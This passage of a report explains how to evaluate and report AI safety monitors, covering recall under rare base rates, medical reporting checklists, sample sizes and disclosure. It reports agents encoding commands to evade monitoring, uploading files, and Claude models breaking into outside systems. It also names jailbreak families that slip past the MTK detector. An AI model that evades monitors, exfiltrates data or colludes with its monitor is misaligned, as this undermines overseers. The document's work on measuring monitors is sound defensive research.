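The estimate of recall can still be very imprecise. Tang and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer records for which they already knew every outcome. The algorithm had caught 63% of the cancers that recurred within three years. They repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients, and 95% of the resulting recall estimates fell between about 45% and 87%. Recurrence was fairly common in that group, at 4.3%.

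When only 1 session in 10,000 is bad, a random sample is much less informative. The example monitor leaves 989,911 sessions unflagged, of which 10 are bad. If reviewers check 10,000 of these at random, there is a 90% chance that they find none of the bad ones. They could then conclude only that the monitor probably missed fewer than about 300 bad sessions, which would mean a recall of at least 23%. If they found one, they would estimate 99 misses and a recall of 48%.

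### Choosing which unflagged sessions to review

Reviewers find more misses if they check higher-scoring sessions more often. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every session has some chance of being selected and each bad session found counts as one divided by that chance.

Suppose 8 of the 10 missed sessions are among the 1% of unflagged sessions with the highest scores. If reviewers spend half of their 10,000 checks on that group, they will find about four misses, each counting as two because they checked about half the group. That leaves only 5,000 checks for the other 980,000 sessions. If those checks find nothing, almost 600 misses could remain there, twice the limit from the random sample. Sampling by score therefore gives a better estimate of misses that scored just below the threshold, but a looser limit on misses with low scores. The prompt injection attacks that Biswas studied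 had scores near zero when detectors missed them, so sampling by score would have found few of them. Choosing sessions with a different kind of monitor might work better.

Pinterest samples content in proportion to its views and its risk score. According to Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation it narrowed the interval by 46%, but relying on the score too heavily made the interval almost three times as wide, because a violation with a low score then had a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight if selected. Making the scores less accurate widened the intervals without biasing the estimates. Tang and colleagues, who used risk scores to direct part of their review, found less benefit. In simulations where the scores were a strong guide to the misses, the intervals were only about 4% narrower on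 average, and there was no consistent gain on the cancer records.

Measuring recall well also takes many confirmed bad cases. Mohl and colleagues calculate that it takes about 100 to measure a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. Finding 100 by random sampling would require 1,000 transcripts at a base rate of 10%, and a million at 1 in 10,000. Even after oversampling flagged transcripts and weighting the results, Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching 100.

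### OpenAI's count of alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reads its employees' sessions with coding agents, including the agents' reasoning and actions. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 produced moderate-severity alerts, and none produced an alert of the highest severity.

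These counts show that moderate alerts were very rare. Even if there were only 10 million trajectories and every alert was false, the false-positive rate at that severity would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the example monitor's rate. People can review 1,000 alerts to find out how many are correct. Through the alerts, OpenAI also found some misbehaviour, including agents that encoded commands to get around monitoring and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

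Estimating the number of bad trajectories requires the monitor's recall, which can't be calculated from the counts. The table assumes that half of the 1,000 moderate alerts were correct. The last column shows how many highest-severity cases there would need to be for the chance of getting no alerts from any of them to be at most 5%, assuming the monitor catches each case independently.

| Recall | Moderate cases in total | Highest-severity cases ruled out |
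| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | about 560 | 2 or more |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5 or more |
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 or more |
| 1% | 50,000 | 299 or more |

Zero alerts are strong evidence that the worst behaviour almost never happens only if the monitor can reliably recognise it, and the monitor's recall may be lowest for that behaviour. An agent that hid sabotage might use the same trick every time, so the monitor could miss every attempt, and the independence assumption would fail. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also share its blind spots or cooperate with it. OpenAI runs other monitors, including older models, which reduces this risk by an unknown amount.

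OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently noticed and reported. This is evidence about recall, because the employees didn't rely on the monitor to find those cases. But employees tend to notice misbehaviour that is obvious or inconvenient, so recall on what they report is probably higher than recall on subtle sabotage.

The monitor also left out less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups. In 10 million trajectories, that could be up to 10,000, or ten times the number of moderate alerts. These trajectories aren't a random sample, so OpenAI can't assume that agents misbehaved equally rarely in them. A weighted human review of unflagged trajectories and some from the uncovered setups would provide evidence about misbehavior in both groups, though it would probably miss very rare sabotage.

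## How to report an evaluation so that deployment performance can be predicted

Operators adopting a monitor usually have to judge it from figures someone else published. To predict how it will perform on other traffic, they need to know how the testers chose their cases, labels and threshold. Medicine has had a standard for reporting such details since 2003, and most of it applies to monitors.

### STARD and STARD-AI

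STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of medical tests. The 2015 version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. More than 200 biomedical journals had endorsed it by 2021, according to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021). *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to tests that use AI. Its developers added or modified 18 items after consulting more than 240 people.

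Many of the items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concern the participants. Researchers state where, when and on what basis they found patients, and whether they took every eligible patient, a random sample or whoever was convenient. They also report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, and what other conditions the rest had. The equivalent for a monitor is to report where the bad and harmless cases came from, how difficult the bad ones were, and what share of the harmless ones resembled attacks.

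Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example of how case selection may affect measured performance. When researchers enrolled every eligible patient, ultrasound scans by emergency clinicians found 70% of blood clots in the leg. More selective studies reported 100%, possibly because they left out difficult or ambiguous cases.

Researchers explain what they treated as the truth (the reference standard), why they chose it, and whether the people applying it knew the test's result. Someone who knows that a test was positive may search harder for disease. The problem is worse if the test helps to determine the truth it is then scored against. *PreAct-Bench*, the benchmark of action sequences with hidden unethical goals, avoided a similar problem by leaving GPT-5-mini out of its ranking of monitors. GPT-5-mini had written the sequences, and it had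 the highest average F1 of any model tested, at 0.852.

Researchers also state whether they fixed the threshold in advance. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick the one that happens to suit their sample, and the test will probably do worse on the next sample. The risk is greatest in small studies.

Finally, a flow diagram accounts for every case from selection to analysis, including those with missing or unclear results. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of heart scans in which some images were unreadable. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 when the researchers counted unreadable scans as errors, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when they handled them in other ways. A language-model judge can also fail to return a usable result because it times out, refuses to answer or returns text that the software can't interpret. Testers should report these cases separately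 and score them as the deployed system would treat them. For example, if the system lets a session continue when the judge times out, a timeout on a bad session should count as a miss.

The selection of annotators matters as well as the selection of cases. *PreAct-Bench* reports that human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.907, well above most models, but that average excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. The paper discloses the exclusion, so readers can allow for it.

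A checklist helps only if researchers follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines in Acute Point-of-Care Ultrasound Research* reviewed 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* looked at 114 studies and found that fewer than 20% included the basic table of test results against true results. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 medical guidelines, lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. This is a reason to keep a checklist for monitors short.

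### QUADAS and the ideal trial

STARD is for people writing up a study, while QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is for people deciding how far to trust one. QUADAS separates bias, which makes a figure wrong even for the kind of patients in the study, from poor applicability, where a figure may be right for those patients but wrong for the reader's.

The current version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, reviewers judge bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. They judge applicability in the first three. They describe the ideal trial for their question before looking at any study, then compare each study with it.

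The ideal trial of a monitor would take a large random sample of live sessions and have careful reviewers label every one without seeing the monitor's outputs. Bad sessions are usually too rare for this, so testers have to collect them separately. Medical researchers call this a case-control design and distrust it because it tends to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest people.

Harmless test cases can come from live traffic, so only the bad cases need a separate source. For those, testers can report recall at each level of difficulty, and readers can then weight the figures by the mix of difficulty they expect in their own deployment.

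*Quadas-3* (2026) also has reviewers assess each estimate instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. This suits monitors well. For example, Anthropic measured its coding monitor's false-positive rate on real tool calls but one of its miss rates on artificial attacks, so a reader could reasonably trust the false-positive rate more than that miss rate.

Some items in medical reporting checklists need changing for monitors. The item on harm to patients from the test would instead cover harm from false alarms, such as interrupted work. The time between the test and the reference standard matters less, because a stored transcript, unlike a disease, doesn't change over time.

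### What to include

The table lists what an operator needs in order to predict a monitor's performance.

| What to report | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The threshold, and the data and rule used to set it | Readers can see whether the testers tuned it to the test results |
| The false-positive rate at that threshold on traffic like that in deployment | The rate on curated prompts can be several times too low |
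| Recall at each level of difficulty | Readers can recalculate recall for their own case mix |
| Recall by uncertainty regime, if the monitor looks for false statements | A monitor that catches guesses may miss confident false beliefs and lies |
| Who or what assigned the labels, and how often they were wrong | A few wrong labels can outnumber the true bad cases |
| Precision and flags per day over a range of base rates | Nobody knows the exact base rate, and reviewers have limited time |
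| Calibration, with the base rate of the test set | A score of 0.95 means something different at another base rate |
| Whether a case is a message, a session or a user | Repeated checks raise the false-positive rate per session and per user |
| The date and the versions of the monitor and monitored model | An update can change the error rates |

Testers should publish counts as well as percentages for each group of cases, so that readers can calculate any other measure and its uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI tests of children's breathing, found that the published figures for many tests were too few to reconstruct the basic table of results.

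If a monitor compares cases with stored examples, its reported version has to include those examples. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the jailbreak detector MTK with 50 random seeds, which changed the examples it used. On Mistral, it caught between 0% and 100% of the attacks from one family, depending on the seed, although its average AUROC changed relatively little. The range was the same when they changed only the stored examples. The seeds in the published version ranked first of 50 by average AUROC for three of the four models and second for the other. The researchers don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results over several draws.

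An evaluation report should state what its labels measure. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an existing benchmark's method had labelled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of giving usable help. They therefore describe their detectors' recall as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harm prevented.

A report should also include coverage, the share of traffic the monitor reads. A monitor with 90% recall that reads only half of the bad sessions catches 45% of them. Gaps in coverage can be large. Anthropic had its bioweapon classifiers turned off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to the news article *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026).

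### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / n

If a monitor raises no false alarms in n cases, its false alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No false alarms in 1,000 cases means the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases with no false alarms.

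A single false alarm raises the requirement considerably.

| False alarms found | Upper limit on the rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

A tester who collects 30,000 cases will probably see at least one false alarm, and so fail to show that the monitor meets the target, unless its true false-alarm rate is far below the target. If the true rate is 0.005%, half the target, the chance of seeing no false alarms is only 22%. If the true rate is 0.001%, the chance is 74%.

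The tester can estimate the false alarm rate by running the monitor on 30,000 random live sessions and having people review only the flagged ones, since an unflagged session can't be a false alarm. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad, only about 3 of the 30,000 are bad, so counting them all as harmless barely changes the rate. The method depends on reviewers recognising which flags are correct.

Measuring recall takes fewer cases but more work, because somebody has to find or create each bad case. With 100 bad cases at a level of difficulty, the 95% interval around a recall of 50% is about ±10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about ±5. A tester who reports four levels separately therefore needs 400 to 1,600 bad cases for intervals of this size.

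These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose 30,000 tool calls come from 300 sessions of 100 calls each, and verdicts within a session have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, which leaves an effective sample of about 5,000 independent calls. If the monitor raised no false alarms, the evaluation would then show only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.06%, compared with 0.01% if all 30,000 calls were independent.

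Attack collections can have the same weakness. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the 500 prompts in one family, SAA, all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. To check their result, they built 850 new prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 11.4% of the originals, so the more varied requests barely changed the result in that case.

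### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a developer reports that a monitor has 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on a benchmark where half the cases are bad. Its precision on that benchmark is 84 / 85, or 98.8%. An operator with a million sessions a day wants to know how the monitor will perform on them.

The developer also reports recall by difficulty, using the earlier example's figures of 95% for overt bad cases and 40% for subtle ones. The operator expects only 20% of bad cases to be overt, compared with 80% in the benchmark, so recall falls to 51%.

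Next, the operator runs the monitor at the same threshold on 10,000 stored sessions from real users. The monitor flags 300 sessions that reviewers judge harmless, so the measured false-positive rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.3%. The operator's best guess at the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

A million sessions then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 51. It also flags 3% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or 29,997. Precision is 51 / 30,048, or 0.17%, so about one flag in 590 is correct.

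Most of the fall in precision comes from the base rate, which alone would lower it from 98.8% to 0.83%. The higher false-positive rate then lowers it to 0.28%, and the lower recall brings it to 0.17%.

The operator is unsure of all three inputs. The share of overt cases could be from none to half, which gives a recall of 40% to 67.5%. The false-positive rate could be between 2% and 5%, which is wider than sampling error alone would give because future users may differ from past ones. The base rate could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. The table shows the combinations of inputs that give the lowest and highest precision.

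| | Lowest precision | Best guess | Highest precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recall | 40% | 51% | 67.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Flags per day | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,700 |
| Bad sessions caught | 4 | 51 | 675 |
| Bad sessions missed | 6 | 49 | 325 |
| Precision | 0.008% | 0.17% | 3.3% |

The forecast predicts the workload much better than the precision. The number of flags varies by a factor of 2.5, because it depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Precision varies by a factor of about 400, mostly because of the base rate. Changing just the base rate moves precision from 0.017% to 1.7%, while changing just recall moves it from 0.13% to 0.22%.

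The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so the operator could instead repeatedly draw a random value from each range and report the middle 90% of the results. But the operator shouldn't draw the inputs independently, because a wave of copied jailbreaks would raise both the base rate and the share of overt cases.

Even the best guess may be enough to reject the plan. At five minutes per flag, 30,000 flags a day would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. If the company can review only 1,000 a day, it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. That would require a higher threshold, where the 51% recall doesn't apply. Developers should therefore publish recall at several false-positive rates, including very low ones.

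### Silent trial runs

Before relying on the monitor, the operator can check the forecast by running the monitor silently on live sessions. It scores the sessions and records what it would have flagged, but doesn't block anything. Existing safeguards stay on, and reviewers can still act if they find something serious. Hospitals test diagnostic software the same way, in what they call silent trials.

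The operator should write down the forecast before deployment, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The flag rate then provides a quick test. If the forecast was that the monitor would flag 2% to 5% of sessions, and it flags 8% in the first week, the forecast was wrong, and the operator can look for the cause before any user notices.

Precision takes more work to measure. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen flags, they should expect to find 0.85 bad sessions at the best-guess precision of 0.17%, with a 43% chance of finding none. At the highest forecast precision, 3.3%, they should expect 16. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on precision, which rules out the upper end of the forecast.

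That result also puts an upper bound on the base rate. If the monitor flags 3% of sessions and fewer than 0.6% of those flags are correct, then correctly flagged sessions make up less than 0.018% of all sessions. If recall is at least 40%, the base rate must be below 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. At a precision of 0.17%, reviewers would have to check about 5,900 flags to find ten bad sessions.

The operator can't easily measure recall on live traffic, but can estimate it by running known bad sessions of each difficulty through the same system. This would also catch faults such as the system cutting off long transcripts before the monitor reads them.

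A silent run can't show how behavior will change once the monitor starts blocking sessions. Users may reword requests, agents may retry blocked actions, and attackers may learn what gets through. The operator should compare results from before and after blocking starts, and repeat the silent run whenever the monitor or the monitored model changes.

### What developers disclose

Developers describe their monitors in system cards (documents published with new models), risk reports and engineering posts, which vary in how much a reader can calculate from them. Anthropic reports false-positive and miss rates for its coding monitor, with the sample sizes and sources, so a reader who supplies a base rate can estimate precision. OpenAI published alert counts for its internal coding agents without either rate, and when it later warned about GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, it didn't specify how far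 an operator should lower the expected recall.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives unusually full counts from a search for rare cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

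Finding all four known incidents is some evidence of good recall, but a search with 47% recall would still have a 5% chance of finding all four if it detected each one independently. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

An earlier search missed an incident because it left out some relevant transcripts. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, but left out a set of others in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found that set, which included the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

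Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. The appendix includes about three pages on evaluations of this monitoring and a separate section on limitations. The public version is redacted, and an outside review suggests that the redactions affected how good the monitoring looked.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards, and they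 weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its checks.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

A developer might object that a full report would tell attackers what the monitor misses. This concern is real, because Tehabsim and colleagues' paper shows readers how to hide harmful requests from the MTK detector. MTK caught 93.5% of their 850 harmful requests on Llama-2 without the SAA ending, but 11.2% with it. On Llama-3, the figures were 96.9% and 0.7%.

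Such a disclosure helps attackers less when they can find the same information themselves. The SAA endings were already public, and an attacker whose request is blocked can keep changing it until it gets through. A monitor that flags sessions without blocking them gives attackers no such feedback, so publishing its weak points would help them more.

Most of the information an operator needs reveals little about how to evade a monitor. This includes the false-positive rate, the sample sizes, the unit of analysis, the versions and the number of flags per day. A developer could publish this information along with average and worst-group recall. It could share the names of the weakest groups, the exact threshold and the monitor's instructions only with customers and outside reviewers.

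Readers then have to trust the reviewers, and it helps if the reviewers can say what the developer removed. In its November 2026 work on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The same terms could apply to a review of a monitor.

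In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

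### When attackers choose the hardest cases

Another objection is that average recall is a poor predictor of how often a monitor will catch an attacker who chooses whatever it catches least often. A forecast based on last month's case mix could then be badly wrong. The objection applies much less to careless users or agents that make honest mistakes, because they don't choose their behaviour to avoid the monitor.

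Worst-group recall, the lowest recall in any group of bad cases, is more useful against such attackers. Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK show how far it can fall below average recall. The thresholds for these results were set on real users' prompts to give a false-positive rate of about 5%, and each of the worst families had 500 prompts.

| Monitored model | Mean recall over 12 attack families | Worst family | Recall on worst family | AUROC on worst family |
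| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 0.902 |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | SAA | 0.2% | 0.918 |
| Mistral | 60.8% | AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 10.8% | 0.925 |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | SAA | 2.6% | 0.850 |

The monitor has its highest average on Llama-3, where it also has its lowest worst-group recall. An attacker who knew to use SAA would get past it almost every time.

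Worst-group recall can also look too low by chance. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 70% in each of 12 groups, and the tester measures it on 20 cases per group. The lowest measured recall will typically be around 53%. The tester can avoid this by using larger groups, or by testing the apparent worst group again on new cases. Tehabsim and colleagues considered only families with at least 50 prompts when they counted severe failures. In 11 of 16 detector-model combinations, at least one such family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20%.

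Recall in deployment can fall below the worst-group recall, because attackers may find a kind of attack that the testers never tried. Testers can reduce this risk by paying skilled people to try to get past the monitor, then reporting how long those people spent and how often they succeeded.

Attackers who need several attempts are easier to catch. If a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, someone who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, but is almost certain to be flagged at least once. Even with 10% recall, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing a flag. This is a good reason to report results per user as well as per message. Per-user reporting doesn't help much if the attacker uses the same trick each time and the monitor always misses it.

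When a developer tries to fix a weak group, the other groups need testing again. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious examples with prompts like those in SAA. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.
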